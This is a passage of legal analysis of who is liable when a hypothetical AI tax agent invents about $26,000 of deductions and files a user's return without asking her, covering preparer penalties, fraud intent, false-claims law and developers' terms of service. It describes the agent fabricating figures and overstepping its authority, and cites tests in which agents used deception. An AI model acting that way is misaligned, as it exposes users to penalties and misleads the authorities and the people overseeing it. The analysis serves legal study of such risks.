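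However, that firm had built its program for tax returns and knew that every job involved one. The maker of a general language model may process Maya's documents without knowing that they concern a return, or that the model's answer will determine a substantial portion of it. The IRS would have a stronger case if the model maker had trained or marketed a version for tax preparation.

How the developer uses the model also affects whether the model maker counts as a preparer. The model maker has not prepared any of the return if the developer's own tax software decides what is deductible and the model only talks to the user. If the developer downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the model maker looks more like the author of a tax textbook than a preparer.

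### The penalty for understating tax

Section 6694(a) penalises a preparer when a return understates tax because of an unreasonable position. The penalty is the greater of $1,000 or half the preparer's income from the return. A position is generally reasonable if it meets one of the two tests that can spare a taxpayer the 20% penalty, and Maya's invented deductions meet neither.

The preparer must also have known, or reasonably should have known, of the position. Nobody at the developer saw Maya's deductions before the agent filed them, so the IRS would have to argue that a company selling finished returns ought to know what is on them. Evidence that the developer's tests had shown the agent inventing deductions would strengthen that argument.

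A preparer can avoid the penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith, but the defence as the IRS manual describes it suits human preparers better than software. It may excuse an isolated error, but not a pattern of errors or the same or a similar error repeated on many returns, and a fault in a program can affect every customer in the same situation. The defence is also unavailable for errors that a general review of the return would reveal, such as $26,000 of deductions with no supporting documents.

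The developer might argue that it relied on the model maker, since a preparer can rely on an outside adviser it has reason to think competent. That defense would fail if the advice was unreasonable on its face. A working system of checks would be better evidence for the developer, because the IRS counts normal procedures in a preparer's favor if the error would rarely occur under them.

The penalty rises to $5,000 or 75% of the preparer's income from the return, whichever is greater, if the preparer wilfully tried to understate the tax or recklessly or intentionally disregarded the rules. A preparer is reckless if it makes little or no effort to find out whether a rule exists and so falls far below the standard of a reasonable preparer. In court, the IRS has to prove that an attempt to understate tax was wilful.

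### A firm with no human preparer

The regulations under section 6694 are based on the assumption that a human made the decision. In each firm, the penalty applies to the one individual who is primarily responsible for the position. The firm also owes the penalty if its management took part in the conduct or knew of it, if it failed to provide reasonable review procedures, or if it recklessly disregarded the procedures it had. Procedurally Taxing's *When Can An Entity Be Subject to Return Preparer Penalties?* (2018) describes advice in which an IRS lawyer concluded that generally only the individual is liable if none of these conditions is met.

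No individual chose Maya's deductions, so the developer could argue that it owes no penalty because a firm is liable only alongside a human preparer. The IRS could reply that the developer is itself the preparer, as X was in 1985. It could also reply that by selling returns without human review or adequate automated checks, the developer failed to provide reasonable review procedures. The second reply fits the current regulations better, because the Treasury adopted them long after the 1985 rulings.

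An executive could also count as a preparer. In *United States v. Elsass*, a court treated a company's sole owner as one. He had prepared many of the returns himself and was the driving force behind the refund scheme. Similarly, a manager who told an agent's engineers to claim a doubtful deduction for every user might be personally liable.

### A $1,000 penalty on a $40 return

Half of Maya's $40 fee is $20, so the developer would owe the $1,000 minimum, which is 25 times the fee. If its conduct was reckless, it would owe $5,000, or 125 times the fee. An accountant who charges $3,000 for a complicated return owes $1,500 for an unreasonable position on it, or half the fee. The minimum therefore makes penalties much larger relative to fees for a cheap service with many customers. If an agent invented deductions on 1,000 returns, the developer would have earned $40,000 in fees and could face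 $1 million in penalties.

The money goes to the Treasury, and Maya still owes her own tax and penalty. She can recover money from the developer only through an accuracy guarantee or a separate legal claim.

### Signing, records and checks on credits

Under section 6695, a preparer must give the taxpayer a copy of the return, sign it, add an identifying number, and keep either a copy or a list of clients. GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026) puts the penalty for several of these failures at $65 each for returns filed in 2026, up to $32,500.

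These duties are hard to apply to a software agent, because the regulation defines the signing preparer as the individual with primary responsibility for the return's accuracy, and a program is not an individual. A return completed by an agent may look like the work of a "ghost preparer", the IRS's term for a human preparer who leaves their number off a return.

In 1985 the IRS avoided the problem by excusing X from most of the section 6695 duties because, it said, X was not involved in actually preparing the return. That reason is hard to reconcile with its ruling that X was the preparer. It would also be a weaker reason to excuse a developer whose servers read Maya's documents and filled in the form. The developer could easily send her a copy of the return and keep one, and its records might help her show the IRS what the agent had done.

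A preparer must also check eligibility before claiming certain credits for a client, such as the earned income tax credit for lower-paid workers. The penalty is $500 per failure before adjustment for inflation, with no annual maximum. If this duty applied to an agent's developer, the developer could owe the penalty each time the agent claimed the credit without asking about the user's children.

### Aiding an understatement and misusing tax data

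Two sets of rules can apply to a developer or model maker even if a court decides that it is not a preparer. One is section 6701, which penalises anyone who helps to prepare part of a return knowing that it will understate someone's tax. The penalty is $1,000 for an individual's return and $10,000 for a corporation's. According to an older edition of the manual, the IRS can impose it on a broad range of people. The penalty requires actual knowledge, so the IRS would find it difficult to impose for deductions that no person at the developer had seen.

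The privacy rules are easier to apply. Section 7216 makes it a crime for anyone in the business of preparing returns to knowingly or recklessly disclose a customer's tax information, or use it for another purpose, without permission. GAO confirmed in 2009 that the section covers people who develop software for preparing or filing returns, and gave the maximum penalty as a year in prison, a $1,000 fine or both. Section 6713 adds a civil penalty of $250 for each unauthorised disclosure or use, up to $10,000 a year.

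*When Is Consent Enough*, an article on AI and tax information, explains that section 7216 also covers companies that provide auxiliary services, whether or not they charge a fee. The section also covers contractors who receive tax information to program, test or maintain tax software. A developer that offers its agent for free must therefore still protect Maya's documents, and a model maker hired to process them may have to as well. Neither could safely use the documents for an unrelated purpose, such as selling her a mortgage, without valid consent or another exception.

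### Whether the IRS has penalised a software company

No published case appears to involve a section 6694 penalty against a company over its consumer tax software. The IRS has usually negotiated with these companies instead. According to GAO's 2009 report, some programs had automatically answered "no" when a return asked about foreign bank accounts. The IRS worked with the companies to make users answer the question themselves. It also had developers remove default answers about the earned income tax credit from software for professionals.

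Companies had their own reason to cooperate, since errors could damage their reputations. They told GAO that they spent tens of millions of dollars a year on testing. Mock and Shurtz have called for a critical look at this informal partnership between the IRS and the software companies because taxpayers increasingly rely on the software.

After GAO's report, the IRS promised to set out by February 2010 what sanctions it could impose on software companies that refused to make changes. It still needed advice from its own lawyers, although it had ruled 25 years earlier that these companies could be preparers. *Improvements Are Needed in Assessing and Enforcing Internal Revenue Code Section 6694* (2013), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, also found problems in how the IRS assessed penalties against human preparers and collected them. GAO reported in 2026 that oversight bodies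 still wanted the IRS to give these penalties priority.

### Rules for filing electronically

The IRS has more practical control over who may send it returns. A company that files electronically for taxpayers must be an authorised e-file provider. The IRS checks applicants' criminal records, credit histories and tax compliance, and can suspend a provider that breaks the rules. A provider that only transmits returns is not a preparer, but one that also makes decisions about their contents can be.

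The IRS also tests software before the filing season. In 2009 it checked that programs calculated correctly, used current tax rates and could connect to its systems, but it did not test whether their guidance helped users file accurate returns. Such checks would not catch an agent that enters a made-up deduction but calculates the resulting tax correctly.

An agent's developer may not need authorisation if the agent fills in the boxes on another company's tax website as Maya would, because the other company transmits the return. The IRS may then see an ordinary self-prepared return from an approved provider.

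GAO's *Taxpayer Information* (2019) found that the IRS did not apply the same data security requirements to all software companies or to all paid preparers.

### The June 2026 alert

On 24 June 2026, the IRS Office of Professional Responsibility issued an alert about using AI in tax work. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* reports that practitioners remain fully responsible for work they produce with AI and must check its facts, citations and calculations. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI* adds that practitioners must understand how the tools work and where they fail. Firms need procedures for training staff, protecting data and vetting outside suppliers' AI tools.

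The alert applies existing standards, known as Circular 230, to lawyers, certified public accountants, enrolled agents (tax specialists licensed by the IRS) and a few other professionals. It does not regulate developers. If an accountant had used the same agent for Maya's return, the accountant would have had to review the deductions and could have faced discipline for approving them. When the developer sells the agent directly to Maya, no professional has that duty.

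Most human preparers are also outside these standards. The IRS tried in 2011 to require testing and continuing education for all paid preparers, but a federal appeals court ruled in *Loving v. IRS* (2014) that the agency lacked the power. The IRS's *Drawing the Line* (2026) explains that the statute allows the agency to regulate "practice" before it, which does not include preparing a return. The court added that preparers are not agents, because they have no authority to bind their clients. Maya's software agent went further than the preparers the court considered, because it submitted her return without asking her.

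### Whether to extend preparers' duties to AI suppliers

In Bloomberg Government, former congressman Ryan Costello called for federal guidance. He wants the IRS to require disclosure when AI prepares a return, mandate human oversight, ban some uses in complex matters and audit poorly supervised AI work more closely. His main concern is start-ups that automate claims for business credits, such as the research credit.

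Swider's experiment is one reason for stricter rules. Taxpayers completing a hypothetical return received advice from either an AI system or an accountant. Some of the advice was aggressive, meaning it lowered their tax where the law was ambiguous. They were more likely to follow the AI system's advice when it was aggressive. A developer competing for such customers may gain from an agent that claims too much, and a penalty would give the developer a reason not to offer one.

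One argument against requiring a person to review every return is that it would raise the price of an agent, and some users might turn to a human preparer who makes more mistakes. GAO estimated that 60% of returns for 2006 to 2009 done by paid preparers contained errors, compared with 50% of those people prepared themselves. In 19 undercover visits reported in 2014, preparers' mistakes changed the refund by anything from $52 too little to $3,718 too much.

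R Street, a think tank that favours limited regulation, joined a coalition opposing continuing-education requirements for human preparers because the requirements would restrict market access. Similar rules for AI suppliers could favour large companies that can afford compliance staff. In *AI and the Regulation of Tax Return Preparers*, Galler and Soled (2025) propose using AI to deal with the problem of unregulated preparers, instead of the mandatory courses and exams that other scholars have proposed. They expect this to raise billions in revenue.

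Congress was considering narrower changes in 2026. The Journal of Accountancy's *Senate bill targets preparers who break the law, expands IRS reforms* explains that preparer penalties do not apply when a preparer alters a return after the client has signed it, because the altered version is not legally a "return". The Senate bill would apply the penalties to these altered versions. That change also matters for an agent that adds a deduction after its user has approved the final version. A House bill, H.R. 6323, would extend the definition of a preparer to those who prepare a "document purporting to be a return", according to Congress.wiki. That wording might cover a return that an agent filed without a valid signature.

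Requiring human review seems excessive for simple returns, where automatic checks against the user's documents could catch many errors at little cost. It is more urgent to settle whether a developer owes the section 6694 penalty when none of its employees chose the tax position. The Treasury could probably do this with a regulation stating that a company which sells completed returns is responsible for the positions its software selects and must have reasonable procedures for checking them. Unlike licensing, the regulation would rely on a penalty that Congress has already enacted.

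## Whose knowledge counts when a filing is false

Maya owes the $1,200 penalty on her tax return even if she never knew about the invented deductions. The harsher penalties for false filings depend on what a person knew, suspected or chose to ignore. Anyone who files a paper in a federal trial court must first make a reasonable inquiry. Someone who claims public money must not act recklessly. The tax fraud penalty and the main criminal offences require knowledge or intent. These rules work well when a person makes up the false statement, but a software agent can make one up and submit it before anyone sees it.

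### Court papers and the duty to inquire

Under Rule 11(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer, or a person without one, who files a paper in a federal trial court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its claims and legal arguments have proper support. If Maya sued the developer in federal court without a lawyer and let her agent write the complaint, she would be vouching for everything in it. Honestly believing that an invented case was real would not protect her, because a reasonable person would have looked it up.

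The Tax Court faced invented cases in *Clinco v. Commissioner* (2026). The IRS calculated that Peter Clinco, a lawyer who also ran a Los Angeles restaurant, had left more than $2.2 million of the restaurant's receipts off his 2015 return. His counsel argued that the IRS's formal notice was invalid without a handwritten signature and cited four cases, three of which did not exist, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Judge Mark Holmes found an unrelated case about relief for innocent spouses at the page cited for one of them, and he suspected that a language model had invented all three. According to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Legal Hallucinations and Evidentiary Failures*, the argument would have failed anyway because the IRS may use digital or delegated signatures.

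The Tax Court has no general equivalent of Rule 11. Its own rule on inquiry covers only pleadings, the documents that set out each side's claims and defences, but counsel had cited the invented cases in a brief. Professional rules also forbid Tax Court lawyers from knowingly making false statements of law and require them to correct any they made earlier. When a brief cites an invented case, the Tax Court therefore has to consider what the lawyer knew, which a district court would not need to do.

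Clinco's counsel may not have known at first that the cases were false. But in its answering brief the IRS pointed out the errors, and counsel left them uncorrected and repeated one in a later list of authorities. After that, counsel could hardly claim ignorance. Holmes warned that such briefs were "a recipe for sanctions" but imposed none. A New York federal court was harsher in *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), entering judgment against a defendant whose lawyer kept filing false citations.

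### Claims for public money and recklessness

The False Claims Act makes a person liable for a false claim on federal funds if they knew it was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The government does not have to prove intent to defraud, and it can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each claim. The Act excludes tax returns, so it does not apply to Maya's deductions. It could apply if her agent sought a federal disaster grant to repair her roof and raised the reported damage from $8,000 to $20,000.

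Delegating the paperwork is not a defence in itself. In *United States v. Krizek* (1997), a federal appeals court held a psychiatrist liable for reckless disregard because he had failed to review the bills that his wife and an assistant submitted to government health programmes for him. A user who let an agent submit many claims without reviewing any would be in a similar position. Maya's single unread application looks more like ordinary carelessness, unless she already knew that her agent made figures up. The Act also covers anyone who knowingly causes a false claim, so a developer who knew that the agent made figures up could be liable too.

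### Tax fraud and false statements

Criminal law generally requires more. Making a false statement to a government agency on an important matter is a federal crime only if the person does so "knowingly and willfully". Perjury on a tax return requires wilfully signing a return that one does not believe to be true. If Maya entered her PIN without opening the return, she knowingly made a false declaration that she had examined it. A prosecutor would still have to prove that she did not believe the figures.

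Section 6663 of the tax code imposes a civil penalty of 75% on any underpayment due to fraud. On Maya's missing $6,000, the penalty would be $4,500 and would replace the $1,200 penalty. If she did not know about the false deductions, she owes no fraud penalty and the $1,200 stands. The IRS must prove fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. If it proves fraud in any part of the underpayment, the law treats the rest as fraudulent too, except for any part the taxpayer shows was not. Suppose Maya noticed one false deduction, worth $1,000 in tax, and let it through. The penalty would still be $4,500 unless she proved that she had missed the others, which would reduce it to $750.

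*Janangelo v. Commissioner* (2026) shows how closely the fraud penalty is tied to the individual. Freeman Law's *Tax Court in Brief* (2026) describes Peter Janangelo as a lawyer, an accountant and an IRS auditor with nearly 20 years' experience. He prepared four years of joint returns for himself and his wife, a retired nurse. One year's deductions came from a business whose only work was to represent his wife in a benefits application that she never filed. He had a cheque marked as payment for a hearing that never took place. The court upheld $25,759 in fraud penalties against him, 75% of the $34,344 in unpaid tax.

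His wife owed no penalty, even for carelessness. All the disputed deductions came from her husband's activities, and the court thought it reasonable for her to rely on a tax professional employed by the IRS. The decision is not a precedent. Like the wife, Maya trusted another preparer with the return, though her agent had no comparable professional standing. The greater difference is that someone in the Janangelo household knew the deductions were false and paid the fraud penalty.

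Maya's position depends on how much she knew. If she told the agent to invent deductions, or saw that it had invented them and filed anyway, she committed fraud using the agent as a tool. Courts also treat wilful blindness as knowledge. Orrick's *Ninth Circuit Requires Fair Use Evaluation Before Issuing DMCA Take-Down Notices* (2015) sets out the two conditions, that the person believed there was a high probability that the fact existed and that they took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Failing to read a return would not normally be enough. Maya would be at greater legal risk if she saw an implausibly large refund, guessed the reason and told the agent not to show her the details.

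Courts usually infer fraud from circumstances such as inflated deductions, missing records and implausible explanations. An agent that invents deductions can produce all of these even when the user is innocent, and it also lets a guilty user blame the software. A record of what Maya typed and what appeared on her screen would then be the best evidence of her state of mind.

### When nobody knew

Suppose the agent's log contains the line "no receipts for charitable gifts; entering $14,000 to reduce tax". If a human preparer had written that, the IRS would have most of the evidence it needs to prove fraud. But the log is on the developer's servers, no employee has read it, and Maya does not know it exists. *Unsettled Law*, a 2024 paper on generative AI, describes the underlying difficulty, which is that neither the people who build a model nor those who use it know specifically what it will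 produce. Nobody owes the fraud penalty, even though Maya's deductions are as false as Janangelo's.

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, notes that AI agents can do things that would be civil or criminal wrongs if a human did them. The law still does not treat an agent as knowing what is in its log, because knowledge, in the legal sense, is a reason to hold a person responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that punishing an agent would also achieve little, since anyone could start another copy under a new identity. The log is not necessarily an admission either, because the explanation a language model writes may not describe how it arrived at the figure.

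Companies have no minds either, but they act through people. *Governing agentic AI* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) summarises Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom a court could question, punish or replace. Courts look for a company's knowledge in its employees, and sometimes combine what several of them knew. Nobody at the developer of Maya's agent knew anything about her deductions, so a court would have no employee knowledge of them to attribute to the company.

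Criminal law has an older rule for people who commit crimes through someone who cannot be guilty, such as a child. The child is called an "innocent agent", and the adult who used the child is the offender. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) discusses applying this rule to programs, with the user or the programmer as the offender. The rule would apply if Maya had ordered the false deductions, but not if neither she nor the developer had a guilty mind.

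### Whether someone else's fraud keeps a return open

Some courts accept another person's intent in place of the taxpayer's when deciding whether the government's usual three-year limit on claiming more tax applies. The limit does not apply to "a false or fraudulent return with the intent to evade tax". In *Stephanie Murrin v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whose intent the phrase refers to.

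Murrin's tax preparer, Duane Howell, put false entries on her returns for 1993 to 1999 to evade tax. She did not cause the entries or intend to evade tax herself. In 2019 the IRS demanded $65,318 in tax and an accuracy-related penalty of $13,064. The court held that Howell's intent was enough to make the demand timely. The Tax Adviser's *Supreme Court lets stand IRS power to assess tax anytime* reports that Murrin owed $328,000 with interest. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal in June 2026.

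The Third Circuit relied on the fact that Congress had not specified who must intend the evasion. In the rules on the fraud penalty, by contrast, Congress referred to the taxpayer's own good faith and, on joint returns, to the fraud of each spouse. The judges concluded that Congress wanted to punish only guilty taxpayers but to let the IRS collect unpaid tax from innocent ones too.

The Federal Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in *BASR Partnership v. United States* (2015). The Pettinati family reduced the tax on the sale of their printing business through transactions devised by Erwin Mayer, a lawyer who knew they were fraudulent. The IRS did not challenge the 1999 partnership return until 2010, and it conceded that the family had not intended to evade tax. The majority held that only the taxpayer's own intent could remove the IRS's deadline. The fraud penalty and the exception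 to the deadline came from the same section of a 1918 Act, and the IRS applied the penalty only to a taxpayer's own fraud, so the majority saw no basis for treating the exception differently.

The Tax Court has refused to follow that decision, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *BASR Opinion Does Not Change Tax Court's View*. In her petition to the Supreme Court, Murrin (2026) complained that the time limit now depends on where a taxpayer sues. Taxpayers who can afford to pay the bill first can seek a refund in the Court of Federal Claims, where the Federal Circuit's rule applies, but those who cannot will usually have to go to the Tax Court.

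The Third Circuit's reading fits the statute's words better, but its rule is hard on people who no longer have the records to defend an old return. If the IRS could reopen Maya's return after 20 years and interest stayed at 7%, her $7,200 in tax and penalty would grow to about $29,000.

### Whether an agent's invention could do the same

No court appears to have decided whether a false figure invented by a program can remove the deadline. The IRS would argue that if it does not matter who intended the evasion, the intent need not be a person's. Courts also interpret the deadline strictly in the government's favour. A log entry about reducing tax looks like evidence of purpose, which is one of the dictionary meanings of intent that the Third Circuit quoted.

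The rest of the dictionary entry helps Maya. It describes intent as the exercise of "intelligent will" by a mind fully aware of what it is about to do and free to choose. The court also took the phrase to mean that someone had planned to avoid tax. Because Howell was a person and Murrin had agreed that he intended to evade her taxes, the judges did not have to decide how far their rule extended. A court would probably require a human's intent, so the ordinary three-year limit would still apply to Maya.

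The result could change if the developer's staff had deliberately made the agent invent deductions to attract customers. There would then be human intent behind every affected return, and the IRS could argue under *Murrin* that no deadline protected any of the agent's innocent users. The users would reply that an engineer who never saw their returns is much further removed than a preparer like Howell.

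### Copyright notices sent by machine

The closest case law on false filings made by programs concerns copyright. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright owner can send a website a takedown notice asking it to remove infringing material. The notice must state a good-faith belief that the law does not permit the use. Anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that something is infringing is liable for the resulting damage. Large copyright owners send these notices in great numbers, and some have delegated the task to software.

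The leading decision is the Ninth Circuit's *Lenz v. Universal Music*. Stephanie Lenz had posted a short video of children dancing to a Prince song on YouTube. An assistant at Universal watched it and added it to a list of more than 200 videos that the company wanted YouTube to remove. His guidelines did not mention fair use, the rule that permits some unlicensed uses of a work. The court held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a notice, but that liability depends on what the owner actually believed. Lenz could go to trial on whether Universal had formed a good-faith belief about fair use. She could not rely on wilful blindness, because she had not shown that Universal thought the video was probably fair use.

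Judge Milan Smith, dissenting in part, thought a false statement should count as knowing when the person making it knows they don't know whether it is true. Under that test, Maya's declaration could count as knowingly false, because she knew she had not read her return when she declared it correct. The test would also apply to almost anyone who signs what an agent has written without reading it.

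A person had reviewed Lenz's video, so the court did not need to decide whether software could form the required belief. It still wrote in 2015 that computer algorithms seemed a valid, good-faith way to process large amounts of material. *Internet and Technology Law* lists this among the passages the judges removed when they amended the opinion in 2016. They did not replace it with a contrary rule, so whether software can form that belief is still an open question.

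*Disney v. Hotfile* came closer to answering the question. The film studio Warner used programs it called "robots" to send notices to Hotfile, a file-sharing site. According to the digital rights group EFF, the robots relied mainly on file names and other superficial details, and nobody reviewed the notices. Judge Kathleen Williams observed that neither the robots nor the employees had determined whether the files had legal uses. In a brief later made public, Warner (2014) argued that the law required actual knowledge of a falsehood and did not require manual review.

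The most damaging evidence was testimony suggesting that Warner knew its robots were removing copies of JDownloader, a free program it did not own, and left the error alone because removing the program helped it fight piracy. Techdirt's *Warner Bros. Has To Reveal The Process By Which It Sends Automated* (2014) reports that the judge found enough evidence for a jury to decide whether Warner was liable, but the parties settled. The judge could consider what the people who ran the software knew, as the Singapore court did with the programmer in *Quoine*.

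That approach suits a company that runs its own robots and makes the statements itself. With a consumer's agent, the developer sees the pattern of errors but Maya signs the filing, so neither has both the knowledge and the legal role that Warner had.

TorrentFreak's *Warner Bros, Hotfile and EFF Fight Over Bogus Automated Takedown Requests* recounts EFF's argument that companies would have reason to remove human reviewers so that nobody could form a guilty belief. A developer could likewise protect itself by not reading its logs. Copyright law does not always reward such ignorance. In the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2013) held Hotfile liable for its users' infringement without requiring proof that Hotfile knew about it, because the company profited from the infringement and had failed to use its power to stop it.

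### Treating the agent's records as the user's knowledge

The law could close the gap by imputing the agent's information to the user, treating her as knowing whatever it had recorded. Agency law often does this with human agents, so a client cannot escape the consequences of a fact by leaving it with an employee. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* lists legal equivalence between AI and human agents as a possible reform, which could extend the same rule to programs, so that users would no longer benefit from not checking what their agents had recorded.

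Applying the rule to the fraud penalty would be too harsh. Maya would owe $4,500 because of a line in a log she never had a chance to read. Murrin owed only the 20% penalty of $13,064, even though her human preparer had committed fraud. At the 75% fraud rate, she would have owed about $49,000. Courts do not attribute a human preparer's fraud to an innocent client when applying this penalty, and there is even less reason to attribute a program's output to its user.

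It would be fairer to treat the developer as knowing what the records contain, because the developer holds them and can search them automatically for deductions without documents. But the developer could then reduce its legal risk by recording less, and Maya would lose evidence she might need to defend herself. The rule would therefore also have to require the developer to keep logs.

### Judging the agent by an objective standard

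Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that because an AI program has no state of mind, the law should presume that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Under their proposal, the people who design, maintain and use the program would have to take reasonable care, even where a human acting alone would be liable only for knowing or reckless conduct. Otherwise, someone could lower their legal duties by replacing a human agent with a program.

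The main argument for a reasonable-developer standard is that the law requires proof of a guilty mind largely to protect human freedom. People might keep quiet or avoid lawful activities if every honest mistake could be punished, but a program has no freedom to lose. Under this standard, a court would ask whether a reasonable developer would have let an agent claim $14,000 in gifts without a receipt, and the answer is plainly no.

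The argument is weaker when the penalty falls on Maya, who does have freedom to lose. Ayres and Balkin recognise this when they discuss defamation. They would keep the ordinary rules for a person who publishes an AI model's false statement, and would expect that person to take reasonable steps to verify it, at least until such errors become rare. Tax law already imposes a 20% penalty on a careless taxpayer. Applying an objective standard to section 6663 would remove the distinction between carelessness and fraud and nearly quadruple the penalty for the same mistake. The standard is more useful for a civil penalty on developers, but Congress would have to enact it wherever a statute now requires knowledge.

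### Treating careless deployment as recklessness

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) look instead at the decision to release the system. A person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, even if they don't foresee the exact harm. A court can blame a developer for choosing to let its agent submit forms without a check when it knows the agent invents figures. Gervais and Nay found in tests that AI agents kept pursuing their goals through repeated obstacles and used deception in negotiations. They argue that as such evidence accumulates, developers will find it harder to say they were unaware of the risk.

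This proposal fits the False Claims Act as it stands, because recklessness is already enough for liability. It does not help with the tax fraud penalty or the offence of making a false statement, which require more than recklessness. Gervais and Nay themselves want criminal law to remain a backstop and suggest that civil liability or administrative penalties will often be more suitable.

The proposal also has trouble with small error rates. Suppose an agent invents a deduction on one return in a thousand. It may still be more accurate than the human preparer its user would otherwise have hired, but if it files a million returns, the developer can expect about a thousand false ones. A court might see the error on Maya's return as an accident unless it looked at the whole service, where such errors would be a predictable result of releasing the agent without a check.

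A developer that never tests its agent may not know its error rate. Gervais and Nay would treat a deliberate refusal to test as wilful blindness, but under *Lenz* the developer must have believed that the falsehood was highly probable. An error rate of one in a thousand does not make a falsehood highly probable in any particular return. Legislators could avoid this difficulty by requiring developers to measure how often their agents invent entries and penalising those that release an agent without doing so. The government would then have to prove only that the developer had not done the tests, which is much easier than proving what anyone knew about Maya's deductions.

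## Product liability and other claims against the developer

Suppose the IRS has charged Maya the $1,200 penalty, and neither the airline nor her bank will refund the $460 she overspent on the ticket, so she seeks about $1,660 from the developer. She cannot claim the missing $6,000, because she owed that tax from the start. Similarly, courts usually let clients who sue careless accountants recover penalties but not the tax itself. Courts disagree about interest, because the client had the use of the money in the meantime.

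### What the developers' terms provide

Maya accepted the developer's standard terms when she signed up for the agent. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for the actions its agents take for them, including purchases. The terms also require users to set appropriate limits, review what the agent does and promptly raise any errors with their bank or payment provider.

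Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) similarly make users responsible for all "Actions", meaning anything the company's Claude models do on a user's behalf. Users accept that these actions may contain errors or not work as intended, and that they should not rely on the actions without checking them independently. Both companies supply their services "as is", with no promise about quality.

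Both also cap what a user can recover. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) set the cap at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic's cap is the greater of $100 and the previous six months' fees. If Maya's developer used either clause and she had paid it only the $40, she could recover at most $100 for both mistakes, about 6% of her loss. Someone paying $20 a month could recover up to $240 under OpenAI's clause and $120 under Anthropic's.

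She might not get even that much. OpenAI excludes indirect and consequential losses, which probably include a tax penalty. Anthropic also excludes direct losses, so its cap matters mainly where a court refuses to enforce the exclusion. Both companies' terms extend these limits to their suppliers. If Maya's developer used a similar clause, a separate model maker could rely on it even though Maya has no contract with it.

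Anthropic's terms also require users to indemnify the company for losses from claims arising out of their use of its services. If a website sued Anthropic over something a user's agent did there, Anthropic could in principle recover its losses from the user. OpenAI requires an indemnity only from businesses.

OpenAI's users also agree to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, unless they opt out within 30 days of opening an account. They give up class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many. The US Supreme Court upheld a similar waiver in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over $30.22 in sales tax. OpenAI lets users bring individual claims in small claims court, which would suit a claim of $1,660, but the cap would still apply.

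Loyal Agents, a project on the duties that AI agents' suppliers owe to users, reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok in April 2026. All four shifted risk to the user, and none accepted a duty of loyalty. The terms for premium versions differed little. However, none expressly denied that the company was the user's agent, as OpenAI and xAI do in their business terms. Maya could therefore still argue that her developer had agreed to act for her and owed her loyalty, but most of the contract would weigh against her.

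A company that builds a tax product on one of these models can promise its customers more. Intuit, for example, has long promised to pay penalties and interest caused by a calculation error in TurboTax. That guarantee might not help Maya, because the arithmetic on her return may be correct.

### Mortenson v. Timberline

The Washington Supreme Court enforced a limit of this kind in *M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corp.* (2000), even though the software had a fault its maker knew about. Mortenson, a large building contractor, used Timberline's program to calculate a bid for work at a Seattle hospital in December 1993. The program displayed an error message 19 times on the day of the bid. Mortenson submitted the figure anyway, won the contract, and then found its bid was about $1.95 million too low.

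Timberline had discovered the bug months earlier and given a corrected version to some customers who ran into it. But its licence limited any claim to the price of the software. Mortenson replied that it had never seen the licence and its contract was the purchase order it had agreed with the dealer.

The majority held that the licence was part of the contract because it came with the software, Mortenson had a chance to read it, and Mortenson accepted it by using the program. The majority also found the limit fair, since such clauses were common in the industry and helped keep software affordable. Justice Richard Sanders dissented, arguing that Timberline could not add terms to a sale the parties had already concluded.

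Maya would find it harder than Mortenson to argue that she never accepted the terms, because a modern sign-up page asks the customer to agree before she can use the service. Her argument that the terms are unfair is stronger, because Mortenson was an experienced business that had lost money on a commercial project. The Uniform Commercial Code, the model law on sales that the court applied, presumes that a limit on consequential damages is unfair if a consumer product injures someone, but not if the loss is commercial. A consumer's tax penalty is neither a personal injury nor a commercial loss.

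California law governs OpenAI's terms, and does not let a company contract out of liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court applied this rule to clauses that merely limit damages. A developer that deliberately made its agent invent deductions therefore could not rely on its $100 cap, but one that released the agent without enough testing probably could, unless Maya persuaded a court that the cap was unconscionable.

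### Whether software is a product

Maya could also sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs, which applies whether or not the parties have a contract. Under product liability law, a company that sells a defective product can be liable without proof that it was careless. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of this law defines a product as a tangible object, but also includes other things that people buy and use in a similar way.

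Courts have long separated products from the information in them. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the book's contents were not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might be more like a chart. A tax agent fits the comparison to a chart well because its user wants it to complete a return rather than provide information to read.

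The best-known ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss the product claims. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to verify users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in its conversations. She also let Garcia proceed against Google as an alleged component maker, a theory that could apply to model makers. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

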